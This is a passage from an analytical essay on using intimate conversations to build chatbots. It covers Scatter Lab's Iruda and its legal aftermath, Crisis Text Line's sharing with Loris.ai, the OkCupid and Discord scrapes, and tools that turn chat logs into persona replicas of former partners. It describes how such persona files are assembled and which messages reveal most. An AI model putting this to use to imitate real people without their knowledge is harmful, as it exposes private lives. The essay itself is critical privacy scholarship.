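The commission's finding covered both training and operation. Its point about what users could foresee applies equally to both, because a user who cannot imagine the chatbot cannot agree to train it. The possibility of showing messages to other people most obviously concerns the response database, since a company that used the chats only for training could argue that nobody would ever read them. Jeon, Go and Namgung (2022) describe the case as the first in South Korea to address whether using personal information as AI training data falls outside the purpose for which a company collected it.

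The commission's chairman, Yoon Jong-in, said "even the experts did not agree" on the answer, and described the debate as more intense than ever before. Park, a lawyer at a firm that advises technology companies, explains why businesses found the decision worrying. A company collecting conversations cannot describe a service it has not yet invented, and going back to everybody for permission later is difficult. Companies therefore write vague purposes into their policies, but the decision makes these worthless.

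This is a real difficulty, but Scatter Lab was not a good example of it, because both apps were still running when the company began to build Iruda. After the scandal, it announced that it would notify users of its next steps through each app. It could have used the same notifications a year earlier to ask for permission. Some users would have refused, and the company would have had to manage with fewer messages.

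Park's other argument is stronger. The law already let companies pseudonymise data as an alternative to obtaining consent. This means removing or replacing identifying details so that nobody can tell whom the data describes without additional information. But finding every such detail in free text is practically impossible, and a company cannot easily tell how thorough it has to be. Park suggests that the authorities should not punish a company for missing some details unless it acted deliberately or with gross negligence, and that legislators should define fair uses of data. Such a rule might have helped a company that had tried hard and failed, but it would have been of little use to Scatter Lab for the training data, from which the company had not even removed phone numbers.

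The penalty was a weak deterrent. Divided among 600,000 users, it came to about 172 won each, or 15 US cents, while a single report from Science of Love had cost about $4.50. The decision was less clear about the other people in the chats. Both Kim and the AI Incident Database's account criticise Scatter Lab for never obtaining these people's consent, but none of the eight violations, as Jo describes them, deals with conversation partners as a separate group. The reasoning on "new service development" is about what users who had logged in could expect. A company might take it to mean that it should write a more specific clause, but the users' conversation partners would still not have agreed to that clause.

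### The lawsuit

Users began to organise a lawsuit within weeks of the scandal. Kang reported in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Personal Information Leak Class Action Lawsuit Officially Begins* that 286 people had applied through an online platform by 21 January 2021. People had to sign up to take part, even though English-language reports call the case a class action, and the great majority of those whose messages Scatter Lab had used never did.

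More than four years later, on 12 June 2025, the Seoul Eastern District Court ruled in the users' favour. According to Hogan Lovells' *Class Action Plaintiffs v. Scatter Lab*, the court found that the company had not obtained clear and meaningful consent. It also rejected Scatter Lab's arguments that it had pseudonymised the data sufficiently and that training the chatbot was "scientific research" and so did not require consent.

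The two defences belong together, because Korean law allows companies to process pseudonymised data without consent for purposes that include scientific research. Nearly any company that trains a model can say it is doing research and run software that removes names. If the court had accepted the defences, developers could have used most private message archives without anyone's permission.

The court awarded 100,000 to 400,000 won per person, or roughly $73 to $290 (Lee, 2025, *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*). These sums are modest for an individual, but hundreds of times larger than the regulator's penalty per user. If all 600,000 users had sued and won similar amounts, Scatter Lab would have owed 60 to 240 billion won, but few of them joined the suit.

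Scatter Lab had appealed by mid-July 2025. Hogan Lovells lists the judgment as effective but under appeal. The higher court does not appear to have ruled by December 2026, so the rejection of the research defence may not be final.

In August 2026 the National Assembly passed an amendment which, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), establishes a lawful basis for using personal information to develop AI in the public interest. A commercial chatbot friend does not seem an obvious fit, but a developer could argue that loneliness is a public problem. Whether such a chatbot qualifies will depend largely on who decides what the public interest includes.

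### The second Iruda

Scatter Lab later rebuilt the chatbot and released it as Luda 2.0. Asia Economy's *Friendly Art Major Oppa and Counseling... Scatter Lab Creates 'Best Friend' AI* reports that the company discarded all the earlier training data and trained the new version on data without specific information about gender or age to reduce bias. The company also decided what made a conversation good for a relationship and chose training data accordingly. For example, if a user says "I'm bad at singing", Luda answers that it hardly matters, since the user is not going to be a singer and only sings for fun.

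A separate model checks users' messages for sexual content, aggression and prejudice. When it finds any, Luda either avoids the subject or gives a prepared reply. A user who attacks a minority may get the answer "Isn't that a prejudice?"

A prepared reply is a stored sentence, like those in the first Iruda's response database, but it doesn't come from anyone's private messages. A company can write or commission such replies, check each one, and use them without revealing anything about anyone. This is slow work, and a few thousand prepared replies would not give a chatbot the variety of 100 million real ones. But the first Iruda did not need variety on the subjects where it had done the most damage.

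The new version was popular, with users spending an average of about 16 minutes a day talking to it. Scatter Lab later created a male character, Kang Daon, and sold its technology to other businesses, beginning with SK Telecom. The company could evidently make an appealing companion without the messages that had caused the scandal, which weakens any argument that it had needed them.

It is harder to judge how far other developers could follow this example, because Asia Economy's article, a favourable company profile, does not explain where the new conversations came from or what the people in them had agreed to. Removing labels for age and gender may reduce bias, but it does not address consent. Luda 2.0 is therefore good evidence that a developer can replace one collection of intimate conversations, but much weaker evidence that a developer can build a companion without using any.

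Scatter Lab's trouble with sexual content continued after it switched to new data. In October 2026, Edaily's *제타, 미성년 성적 유해 논란…청소년 하루 3시간·월 10만원 제한 추진* (2026) reported criticism of the company's current character chatbot, zeta, for generating sexual conversations involving underage characters. Scatter Lab responded with plans to block harmful conversations and to limit users aged 19 and under to three hours a day and 100,000 won a month. The cause may be quite different this time, but companies should not assume that replacing the data blamed for one chatbot's bad behaviour will prevent the next case.

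### The five parameters

The messages went through a series of flows, some of which are much easier to defend than others under contextual integrity. The subjects were always the two people in the chat and anyone they discussed. The type of information also stayed the same, since the words did not change, although Scatter Lab treated them first as evidence of affection and later as samples of speech. The sender, recipient and transmission principle changed repeatedly.

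| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| KakaoTalk chat | One partner or friend | The other | In confidence |
| Upload | The app's user | Scatter Lab, as relationship adviser | In exchange for a report, usually without the other person's knowledge |
| Training | Scatter Lab, as adviser | Scatter Lab, as chatbot developer | By a vague clause that users accepted by logging in |
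| Reply | Scatter Lab, through Iruda | Any user of Iruda | By automatic selection, without the writer's knowledge |
| GitHub file | Scatter Lab | Anyone | By open publication |

Uploading the chat is harder to justify than Daniel's asking a close friend for advice, because the user gives the entire conversation to a business. Still, the user's reason comes from the relationship, and a partner who found out might be hurt but not think it outrageous. The business, like the friend, would owe that partner some discretion afterwards.

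The data never left the company during training, so someone who looked only at the names of the parties would conclude that there had been no new flow. This is why the theory identifies senders and recipients by their roles. People gave their chats to the company in its role as an adviser, and the company passed them to itself in its role as a manufacturer. Anyone who finds that description strained has a good reason to support Datta's proposal to add use as a sixth parameter, because the change from analysing a couple to imitating one would then be enough by itself to create a new flow.

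Iruda's replies are the clearest breach because they showed strangers sentences from other people's private messages. The commission came close to the same judgment, without using the theory, when it asked what users could have expected and who might see their words. The people who bore the risk were not the ones who benefited, even if, as a defender could argue, Iruda gave hundreds of thousands of people some companionship and most replies revealed nothing about anyone. The practice would also undermine the apps that supplied the messages, because few people would submit their messages for advice if they expected a chatbot to repeat them.

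Better filtering would have removed the addresses and account numbers, and might have allowed the pseudonymisation defence to succeed in court. But it would not have changed any of the senders, recipients or transmission principles in the table, because Iruda would still have sent strangers sentences that women had written to their partners.

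## Earlier scandals: Crisis Text Line, OkCupid and scraped chats

Scatter Lab defended Iruda by saying that users had accepted its terms and that it had removed identifying details. Crisis Text Line offered much the same defence a year later. Two students who published OkCupid profiles in 2016 argued that the profiles were already public, and researchers who have since scraped chats from Discord and Reddit point to the value of their work and the precautions they took. None of the published accounts shows that any of this material trained a companion model. But a developer accused of misusing intimate conversations could offer any of these defences, so it matters how sound they are.

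### Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai

Crisis Text Line is an American charity whose trained volunteers counsel people in distress by text message. Becker's Hospital Review's *Suicide hotline shares data with own for-profit, raising ethics concerns* reports that the charity exchanged 219 million messages between its launch in 2013 and January 2022, and that it claimed to have the world's largest mental health dataset. On 28 January 2022, Politico revealed that the charity had shared conversations with Loris.ai, a company it had helped to create. Levine's *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff, raising ethical questions* reported that Loris used "a sliced and repackaged version" of the data to make and market customer service software. The charity described the data as wholly "anonymized". It ended the arrangement on 31 January, after a backlash from privacy experts, politicians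 and the public, described in Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*.

One of the charity's directors, danah boyd, then published an unusually frank account of how this had happened. She is a Microsoft researcher who has spent her career on privacy and the ethics of technology, and she writes her name in lower case. In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective*, boyd (2022) says the board approved a series of uses, each a little further from the conversation in which someone had asked for help. The charity had to store messages so that people could resume a conversation hours or days later. It then used stored conversations to train new volunteers. When more people texted than the volunteers could answer, software analysed the incoming messages and moved the people at greatest physical risk to the front of the queue, and the charity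 used earlier texters' messages to improve that software. It also let outside researchers study "scrubbed" conversations, with identifying details removed, if their projects could help its work.

The idea for Loris came from the volunteers, who kept telling the board that their training was useful at work and at home. The charity's founder, Nancy Lublin, proposed selling similar training to companies. The board let her start a separate business, in which the charity kept a significant share, and agreed to give it scrubbed data on terms similar to those for researchers. Some directors hoped that dividends or a sale of shares would eventually help pay for the helpline, while boyd voted in favour because she thought that fewer people would need a crisis line if more learned to handle a crisis. She writes that she would not have done so "knowing what I know now".

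The terms of service permitted uses of this kind, and texters got a link to them when they first made contact. But boyd writes, "A ToS is not consent," and she had advised everyone involved to assume that nobody would read the document. The terms also said that texters could delete their data by sending a codeword, but the charity relied on its volunteers to explain this to anyone who asked, and few people in a crisis would think to ask. People can do without a companion app if they dislike its terms, but someone who texts a helpline at night may have nowhere else to turn. Their acceptance of the terms is therefore very poor evidence of what they would have agreed to on an ordinary day.

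She also argues that consent should sometimes give way to other values. She supports the charity calling the emergency services without a texter's agreement if the texter is in immediate danger of dying, as most people probably would. But the charity does that to save a life, and nobody's life depended on customer service software. Her better argument is that volunteers who learn from past conversations can help people in the same position as the earlier texters, so it would have been unethical not to use the conversations in this way. That is persuasive for the helpline's own training, but much less so for a company that trains people to deal with customers.

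The claim of anonymity is also weak, because the charity took sensible precautions that wholly anonymous data would not need. According to boyd, it gave researchers limited access under contract because someone might still be able to work out who had written a scrubbed conversation. Loris received its data under a similar agreement.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, had previously supported the charity's efforts to prepare data for academic research. But EPIC (2022) argued that commercial use of crisis messages violated their intimate nature "regardless of how the data is processed and scrubbed". This objection is stronger than one about inadequate scrubbing, because it holds even if nobody ever recognises a texter. The charity chose research projects for their value to its mission, whereas a company that sells customer service software has to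 please its customers. That gives a reason to treat academic and commercial use differently, even though a company could teach thousands of people to listen better and a bad academic study helps nobody.

In terms of contextual integrity, the texter first sends information about their distress to the volunteer. The subjects are the texter and anyone the texter describes, and the transmission principle is that the information is shared in confidence, in return for immediate help. When the charity shares the conversation with Loris, the charity becomes the sender and the company becomes the recipient. Scrubbing makes the information less revealing but does not change whom it is about. The transmission principle is now a contract to which the texter is not a party. Sharing the conversation might be excusable if it served the purposes of a helpline, as boyd hoped it would, but it could also deter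 people from texting.

The volunteers, who had given their time to a charity, also wrote much of each conversation. A companion's developer would most want their replies, since a model fine-tuned to comfort people would learn from them. According to *Crisis Text Line and the Silicon Valleyfication of Everything*, the charity dismissed a volunteer named Tim Reierson in August 2021 after he raised concerns internally. On a website he set up to press for reform, he wrote that the charity both provides a vital public service and takes advantage of people at their most vulnerable.

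When Crisis Text Line ended the arrangement, it asked Loris to delete the data it had received, and said that Loris had not accessed any since the beginning of 2020. A commenter in the forum discussion *Suicide hotline shares data with for-profit spinoff* pointed out that this would not remove models Loris had already built. Scatter Lab, by contrast, had promised to destroy its model but keep the original messages. Crisis Text Line still believes that anonymised conversations may help other people, and in its *Data Philosophy* it promises to share insights from them "in an ethical manner".

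### OkCupid profiles that were "already public"

In May 2016 two Danish students, Emil Kirkegaard and Julius Bjerrekær, published a dataset of profiles from the dating site OkCupid. Hackett (2016) reported in *Researchers Caused an Uproar By Publishing Data From 70,000 OkCupid Users* that it covered nearly 70,000 people and included their usernames, political leanings, drug use and intimate sexual details. The students had scraped the data between November 2014 and March 2015 without asking the users or the company. When critics objected, Kirkegaard replied on Twitter, "Data is already public." In their draft paper, the students argued that the release "merely presents it in a more useful form".

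This was roughly true of some of the data, since anyone could find many users' ages, photographs and profile texts through Google. But the dataset also contained answers to about 2,600 of the survey questions that OkCupid used to match people. The site showed a user's answer only to people who had logged in and answered the same question, so someone who wanted to know whether a possible date took drugs had to answer that question too. The transmission principle was therefore reciprocity, and the release removed it by letting anyone read thousands of people's answers without giving their own.

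The students knew about this condition and thought it too weak to matter. *FAQ about the OKCupid dataset* (Kirkegaard and Bjerrekær, 2016) points out that an account was free and that the site's terms warned users that anything they submitted "might potentially be publicly accessible". Users could also mark an answer as private, and the students did not collect those answers. They compare their scraping to taking pictures in an ordinary pub, where nobody expects privacy.

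Their best argument is that users could make answers private, so those who left an answer visible had accepted that some strangers would see it. But those strangers were other people looking for a partner, reading one profile at a time. A warning that information may get out is also not permission to take it, just as a gym's disclaimer about stolen wallets does not permit theft. Scraping profiles also differs from taking pictures in a pub, which does not usually produce a list of everyone's sexual preferences.

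The dataset contained no real names, but people often use the same username on several sites. Scott Weingart, a digital humanities specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, guessed on Twitter, without testing it, that more than 10,000 of the users would be easy to identify. The students had left out profile photographs, and they acknowledged that facial recognition software could match such photographs to Facebook accounts. Yet they kept the usernames partly so that somebody could later retrieve the missing parts of each profile, which Hackett reports included the photographs.

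Michael Zimmer, who studies the ethics of internet research, used contextual integrity to answer the students. In *New article* (Zimmer, 2018), a post introducing his paper *Addressing Conceptual Gaps in Big Data Research Ethics*, he rejects the claim that privacy concerns are irrelevant once data is public. Under the framework's five parameters, the subjects stay the same, but the students replace the users as senders, and the recipient changes from another person on the site to anyone with an internet connection. The type of information changes from single answers on a page to a record that links a person's politics, drug use and sex life. The terms of sharing change from reciprocity to open publication.

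The two students' mistake was also present in American research rules, which exempted studies of existing public datasets on the assumption that they posed only minimal risk. Metcalf (2017) objects that the risk depends on what people do with the data next, including what other data they combine it with. Researchers need not avoid all public material, though. Zimmer (2018) also argues that a rule against ever quoting tweets could be paternalistic, because it would overlook people who had carefully written them for the public.

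The students had posted the dataset on the Open Science Framework, a site where researchers share their work. Retraction Watch's *Publicly available data on thousands of OkCupid users pulled over copyright claim* (2016) quotes an account by Brian Nosek, who directs the organisation behind the site. His staff learned on Wednesday 11 May that the file might identify people, and by that evening they had asked Kirkegaard to remove it or make it private. He put a password on it on Thursday morning. On Friday the staff finished their review and removed the file with his agreement. OkCupid filed a copyright claim that evening, and the staff closed the whole project while they dealt with it. They had therefore already removed the file because of the risk to users before the copyright claim mentioned in the headline.

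By then people had downloaded the dataset more than 500 times, according to Privacy International's *Researchers release a dataset of 70,000 users' OkCupid profiles*. In July 2021 an account with the name of a programming tool posted a copy on Figshare, another site for research data. *OKCupid Datasets* (Spyder IDE, 2021) lists 68,371 records and calls the copy "a public dataset", which was accurate by then only because the students had published the data.

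The students faced few consequences. They had done the work in their spare time, so no university ethics board had reviewed it, and Aarhus University, where Kirkegaard was studying, said his actions were entirely his own responsibility. Their paper came out in November 2016. The Danish data protection agency sent Kirkegaard questions but dropped the case in July 2017. The dataset contains survey answers and no conversations, so a developer of companion models could use it to invent characters but not to train a model to converse.

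### Two billion messages from Discord

Later researchers have taken more care over anonymity. In February 2025 a team at the Federal University of Minas Gerais in Brazil presented a collection of messages from Discord, a platform where people chat in communities called servers, in *Discord Unveiled* (Aquino, Bento and colleagues, 2025). The collection contains 2,052,206,308 messages from 4,735,057 users, sent between May 2015 and December 2024. Automated accounts sent about 364 million of them, and people wrote the other 1.7 billion or so.

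The team began with Discovery, a directory in which anyone can browse public servers and read their messages without joining. They found 31,673 servers, chose 10% at random, and between 17 December 2024 and 2 January 2025 downloaded the messages in their public channels. Servers in the directory have at least 1,000 members and must avoid sexual content, so these are not couples' private messages, though they include conversations about mental health and online dating.

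There is a good case for research of this kind. Twitter and Meta have restricted access to their data, which makes it harder for outsiders to study large platforms. Discord leaves much of its moderation to users, and researchers could use the dataset to study how well that works, how misinformation spreads, or how people talk about self-harm in different languages. The team could not realistically have asked 4.7 million people for permission, but it chose to collect data on that scale. A smaller study could have asked the servers' moderators for permission and told the members.

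To protect users, the team replaced usernames with pseudonyms and removed display names. They also hashed user and message numbers into 12-character codes. Hashing always turns the same number into the same code and is hard to reverse. They replaced user numbers that appeared inside messages with the matching codes. Aquino and colleagues acknowledge that no such process can guarantee anonymity.

The main problem is that the message text is otherwise largely unchanged. If someone calls a friend by name in a message, replacing the friend's username does not remove the name. Each file also includes the server's ID, and the messages keep their time of posting, so anyone who wants to know who wrote a striking message could look for it on the server, if it is still there. The hashing may also be flawed. Discord user IDs are not secret, and the paper does not mention adding a secret value to the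 hash. Without one, anyone who knows a person's ID could compute the hash and find everything that person wrote on the sampled servers.

Discord instead objected that scraping without written consent broke its terms, and its spokesperson said the company was investigating, according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Dump 2 Billion Scraped Discord Messages Online*. Aquino and colleagues maintain that they followed the rules of Discord's API, the official means by which programs request data, and that users had accepted terms under which these servers are public. This dispute is mostly about the company's permission, and settling it would not show what the people who wrote the messages expected. The paper is inconsistent on that point, calling Discord "semi-private" when explaining why the platform is worth studying and public when defending the collection.

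The release was still much more careful than some others. 404 Media's *Discord Shuts Down Spy Pet Bots That Scraped, Sold User Messages* describes a service that sold access to messages until Discord banned its accounts. Another programmer's tool, Searchcord, showed chat histories without anonymising them, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Scrape 2 Billion Discord Messages and Publish Them Online*. Tools like these undermine the Brazilian team's safeguards, because anyone can match a pseudonymous message with the same message under its author's username if both collections contain it. The repository hosting the team's dataset later suspended downloads at the request of the conference's programme chairs, although a copy had apparently reached the Internet Archive.

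Aquino and colleagues list "domain-specific chatbots" among the possible uses of the data, and much of the preparation for building one is already done. The dataset links replies to the messages they answer, so a program could extract pairs like those in XiaoIce's response database. Emoji reactions could roughly indicate which replies people liked. Because each person's pseudonym stays the same, a developer could also gather years of one person's messages and condense them into a persona file. Researchers need consistent pseudonyms to study how people behave over time, so removing this risk would have made the dataset less useful.

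### Screenshots of companion chats

Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025), in *Illusions of Intimacy*, collected conversations much closer to a companion's own training data. Most earlier studies of people's relationships with chatbots relied on interviews, surveys and other self-reports. But users of Replika, Character.AI and Chai often post screenshots on Reddit that show what the chatbot wrote. The team took posts from January 2022 to December 2023 from an existing Reddit archive and found 107,033 images, of which 39,554 contained conversations with chatbots.

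They then used a vision-language model to transcribe each speech bubble and label its speaker as user or chatbot. This produced 216,345 turns, or between five and six per conversation. Three annotators checked a sample of 200 screenshots and found the transcription about 90% accurate. Chu and colleagues say they used only public posts, removed usernames and identifying metadata, and reported their results in aggregate. The paper links to the code and data.

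These users had agreed to more than the people in the other cases. They chose which parts of a chat to post for strangers to read, usually under a pseudonym. The other party was a chatbot, so no other participant's consent was missing, though a user might have told the chatbot about a partner. But the users had posted pictures, and transcription makes the words in them searchable. Removing a username also does not remove a name that the user typed to the chatbot. The paper prints a few exchanges word for word, including one in which a user writes about suicide. The team excluded posts marked as deleted in the archive, but this would not help someone who deleted a post after the archive had copied it.

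| Parameter | Discord messages | Reddit screenshots |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Server members, then the research team | The user who posted the chat, then the research team |
| Recipient | Other members and visitors, then anyone with the dataset | Readers of the forum, then anyone with the dataset |
| Subject | Members and the people they mention | The user and anyone the user described to the chatbot |
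| Type of information | Remarks in a conversation, then a record of each member's remarks over years | Pictures of a chat, then searchable text with labelled speakers |
| Transmission principle | Open conversation, then copying without asking | Voluntary posting for other fans, then copying without asking |

Both teams can argue that the research was worth these changes, but analysing people's messages is easier to justify than publishing them. Crisis Text Line made mistakes, but it vetted outside researchers and bound them by contract. Once a team has put a dataset online for anyone to download, it can do little to stop a company from using it for something else.

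A developer who obtained the Reddit transcripts could pair each user's message with the chatbot's answer and fine-tune a model on the result. The transcripts contain roughly 118,000 chatbot replies, nearly twice as many as Chai had when it began training its reward model. The resulting companion would probably be rather strange, because Chu and colleagues warn that people tend to share sensational exchanges, and a moderation system found extremely harmful content in 26.78% of the dialogues. The model would also be learning from other companies' chatbots, so it might pick up habits its developer did not choose. The transcripts would be more suitable for training a filter to recognise harmful replies.

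Chu and colleagues recommend that future studies use full chat histories volunteered by users. These would be more representative than screenshots, and the researchers could ask each person whether a developer may also use the chats.

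## Replicas of former partners made from chat logs

In 2026, some young people in China began making chatbots that imitate their former partners. Zhang writes in *China trend of AI replicas of exes sparks debates about emotional cheating* that users typically give an AI tool old chat logs, photos and social media posts, then add memories of trips, eating habits and past arguments to improve the result. Unlike Scatter Lab, which put thousands of women's messages into a chatbot for strangers, each of these users copies one person, mostly for themselves.

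The best-known tool is ex.skill, also called Ex-Partner.skill. A "skill" is a folder of written instructions that an AI agent (a model that can open files and run programs) loads when needed. The tool's developer, who goes by Xiaoman, originally wanted to talk to her late grandmother, according to Shidian Renwuzhi's *分手后最狠的一招* (2026), a Chinese feature on the trend. She released it as a tool for replicating former partners because she thought people would find them easier to approach than the dead. About a month after she created the project, it had 5,317 stars, which programmers use to bookmark code, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *ex-skill*.

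Xiaoman credits Colleague.skill, the tool for preserving departing colleagues' expertise, with the idea of distilling a person into a skill. Asia Business Daily's *Just Like My Ex-Girlfriend* reports that the tool's creator, the engineer Zhou Tianyi, has warned people against using the technology to replicate others. That warning is hard to reconcile with the tool's setting for relationships and with the separate ex-skill that SourcePulse lists from the GitHub account hosting Colleague.skill.

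### From chat export to persona file

Several versions of the tool are circulating. *create-ex*, by eramabb8026, gives the full instructions for one. Suppose Daniel wants a replica of Ines, his former partner. The tool first asks him for a nickname, some basic facts about the relationship and a sentence about Ines's personality. Only the nickname is required.

He can then export his chats from WeChat, China's main messaging app, with a separate program, or let the tool read the message database on his Mac directly. The tool also accepts screenshots, social media posts and photographs, from which it extracts dates to build a timeline. If he has no files, it will work from his description alone.

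A language model reads all this and makes two sets of notes. One covers the couple's shared memories, including their routines and how they argued. The other covers how Ines writes, what upsets her and how she behaves in a relationship. The model also turns Daniel's labels into rules, so "clingy" might become an instruction to ask where he is when he takes a long time to reply. After Daniel approves a short summary, the tool saves the notes as memories.md and persona.md and combines them into a single set of instructions.

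*Ex-Partner.skill*, the project's documentation, lists five layers in the persona: hard rules, identity, speech style, emotional patterns and relationship behaviour. The hard rules override everything else. When Daniel sends a message, the model's instructions are to decide from the persona whether Ines would answer and in what mood, then look for relevant memories and write the reply in her style.

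If a reply seems wrong, Daniel can type "she wouldn't do that" and the tool adds a correction to the file. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that corrections can encode the editor's bias and make disputed matters look settled. This is a serious weakness in a record of a failed relationship, because if Daniel believes that Ines started every argument, he can keep correcting the replica until it behaves as if she did.

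Nothing in create-ex fine-tunes a model, so Ines's messages do not enter a model's weights at this stage, although Asia Business Daily describes users as "training" an AI on their chats. The messages could still enter the weights if the company running the model later trained on what Daniel sent. ara.so's *ex-skill-distill*, a guide to ex.skill, says that all data stays local and goes nowhere "except your configured LLM provider". This is a large exception, because the messages have to go to the provider's model to be analysed.

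The tool has a command for deleting a replica, for which ex.skill offers the gentler name "let-go". In create-ex, the command erases the replica's folder but not Daniel's original export, the temporary copy the tool makes while reading it, or anything the provider has kept.

### Copying jealousy and arguments on purpose

The documentation makes clear that these tools are meant to copy relational behaviour. *Ex-Partner.skill* lets the user choose among four attachment styles (secure, anxious, avoidant and disorganised), which are psychologists' categories for how people handle closeness. Its personality tags include "Clingy", "Jealous", "Insecure" and "Silent treatment", and it records the couple's "fight patterns" among their shared memories. create-ex includes a sample description of an anxious, clingy woman who brings up old arguments. The ex-skill from Colleague.skill's account has six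 layers, including one for conflict and boundaries and another for subjects that upset the person.

ara.so advises users that late-night chats are the most informative material, followed by records of fights, with everyday messages last. If a replica seems generic, the guide recommends adding more of the first two. These are also the messages that the other person would probably least like anyone to reuse.

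When a replica sulks because its persona file describes sulking, the copying is deliberate, unlike behavioural contamination. It is also easier to investigate, because anyone with access to the file can look for words like "clingy", which is not possible with a fine-tuned model's weights.

It is less clear how well the replicas follow such instructions. Shidian Renwuzhi reports that they can sustain a realistic argument, but also quotes a user who found the replica very similar in tone to the real person but easier to placate. General-purpose models are heavily trained to be agreeable, which may soften their imitation of a difficult person. Users may also correct the replica when it is unpleasant but not when it is kind.

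Another user made a replica to help her through the worst period after a break-up. It messaged her unprompted, saying that the man who had betrayed her was "dead" and that it had been with her all along. Such a message could discourage someone from moving on, but the anecdote does not show why the replica produced it. Her former partner might have talked that way, or the model might have matched the melodrama of the situation.

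### How well messages reproduce a person

For *IMPersona* (2025), Shi, Jimenez and colleagues built models from participants' private messages and had them chat with the participants' acquaintances. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), some set topics, such as whether a hot dog is a sandwich, tested only style, while others, such as a song that puts you in a good mood, required personal knowledge. The acquaintances thought they were talking to the real person in 44.44% of conversations with fine-tuned models that had a memory system, compared with 25.00% for the best approach based on prompting. Shi and colleagues found it concerning how well even a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, could imitate people.

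*Individual Turing Test* (2026) compared ways of simulating a volunteer from about ten years of their private messages, asking people to choose the reply the volunteer was most likely to have written. Five strangers chose some of the simulated replies at least as often as the real ones, but seven acquaintances chose the real ones most often. Fine-tuning was better at everyday chat, while methods that searched the archive for relevant messages were better at opinions and preferences. A plausible reason is that someone's everyday style appears in thousands of messages, while their view of a particular subject may appear in only one or two, which a search can find.

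Wellyanto and colleagues devised a harder test, the Personal Imitation Game. An interrogator chats by text for up to ten minutes with two players, a target whom the interrogator knows and someone impersonating the target. They discuss a set problem, such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper, so that the interrogator cannot just ask about last year's birthday present. The interrogator then picks which player is the target. In ten groups of three people who knew each other well, the interrogators were right in 17 of 30 rounds, hardly better than guessing.

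The team then built a system to imitate its lead author, using 434,085 messages from six platforms. The system ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, without fine-tuning. Before each reply, it retrieved 50 passages from the message archive and gave them to the model, along with the author's personality test results, notes on his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography.

In ten rounds, the author's friends chose between the system and another friend pretending to be him, and they picked the system seven times. In another twenty rounds, the system played against the author himself, and the interrogators correctly picked him 13 times. With random guessing, there is a 34% chance of a split at least as uneven as 7 to 3, and a 26% chance of one at least as uneven as 13 to 7. The study therefore does not establish that the system imitates the author better than his friends do, or that his friends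 can tell the system from him.

The interviews afterwards are more informative about the system's faults. It overused the author's favourite emojis and repeated "Yo bruh" three times in the same format. It did not respond to a mention of New Orleans, where the author and the interrogator had attended a bachelor party. It also did not object when one interrogator called it incompetent, which the real author would have done. The instructions to stay on topic may have made it less likely to argue. Still, when the team asked directly, only 6 of the 20 participants said they had suspected an AI.

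These results apply only loosely to replicas of former partners. The participants in the AI rounds were all male friends of one man. He had written the autobiography himself, whereas Ines would contribute only messages she had sent for other reasons. Newer models would probably do better than Gemini 1.5 Pro. The interrogators were also trying to catch an impostor, while someone who makes a replica may want to be convinced. One user of ex.skill estimated, without measuring it, that the tone was about 75% similar. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the skills reproduce a person faithfully.

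### What a persona file reveals

A persona file can expose a lot about someone even if it is bad at fooling their friends. Wellyanto and colleagues measured only how well the files fooled friends. Xiang and colleagues examined exposure with their simulated users, by asking a language model whether each file reflected particular facts and traits from the user's profile. When they followed Colleague.skill's method with OpenAI's GPT 5.4, the files retained 55% of the profile overall, including 88% of the items about communication style and 71% of those about personality, but only 5% of demographic details such as name, age and birthplace. Someone who checked a file for names could conclude that it was harmless, even though it preserved most of what made the person recognisable to a friend.

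Xiang and colleagues also tested agents that used the files. With the same method and model, an agent correctly answered about half of the direct questions about the person. To measure imitation, they counted how often the agent's writing contained the person's characteristic expressions. If *r* is that rate, the score is

(*r*_file − *r*_none) / (*r*_full − *r*_none),

where the three rates come from an agent with the persona file, one with no profile, and one with the complete true profile. A score of 0 means that the file added nothing, and a score of 1 means that it was as useful as the full profile. Colleague.skill's method scored 0.19 with GPT 5.4, and the highest overall score for any model and method was 0.40. The simulated users had been asking an assistant for help with things like calculations, so the tests do not show how much a file made from love letters would reveal.

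The defences they tried did not work very well. Rewriting each message in neutral language before sending it reduced the share of the profile in Colleague-style files from 55% to 48%. Adding false personal details after a conversation reduced it only to 53%, and the imitation score rose slightly. They also planted an unusual habit in the messages as a watermark, so that the person could later recognise an unauthorised copy. When planted during the conversations, the habit was detectable in 40% of Colleague-style files, but agents using those files never displayed it.

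A person cannot rewrite messages that a former partner already has, so *CounterPersona* adds new messages that contradict the old ones. The method infers which way the person leans on 16 dimensions of personality and communication, such as politeness and emotionality, and reverses each one. It puts up to three compatible traits into each new turn or sentence, then rewrites the text to make the behaviour look like a long-standing habit. The new text makes up about a fifth of the enlarged archive.

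Three language models then rated how much the persona files made before and after this addition differed in personality and behaviour, from 0 (no difference) to 100. For conversations that crowd workers wrote in fictional roles, CounterPersona scored 64.22, compared with 23.58 for adding the same amount of ordinary chat. For real work emails, it scored 43.50, compared with 21.56 for asking a model to write the opposite of the person's usual style. Each test used ten people's records and four tools for making persona files.

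This could help an employee who still writes emails for the company that is copying them, but it would be of little use to Ines. If Daniel had 40,000 of her messages, she would have to send him about 10,000 more of similar length, in a false personality, after they had separated. She would first have to know about the replica, and he could exclude the false messages by exporting only those from before the break-up.

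### A log with two authors

Daniel has legitimate access to the messages because Ines sent them to him. People keep old letters after a relationship ends, and few would say that rereading them violates the other person's privacy. Contextual integrity helps explain what changes when he makes a replica.

| Parameter | Original chat | Analysis of the log | Chat with the replica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | Ines or Daniel | Daniel | A model writing as Ines |
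| Recipient | The other partner | The company that runs the model | Daniel |
| Subject | The couple and anyone they discuss | The same people | The same people, but chiefly Ines |
| Type of information | Messages | Messages, which the model turns into a profile of Ines | New sentences in her style, with details from the log |
| Transmission principle | In confidence, between partners | By Daniel's choice, on the company's terms | At Daniel's request, without Ines's knowledge |

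The analysis departs most clearly from the original norms. A company receives the whole conversation, including what Ines wrote about her father's drinking, with only Daniel's consent. The type of information changes too. Ines may have told Daniel that she was frightened of losing everyone, but the analysis produces a written assessment of her attachment style, which she never gave him.

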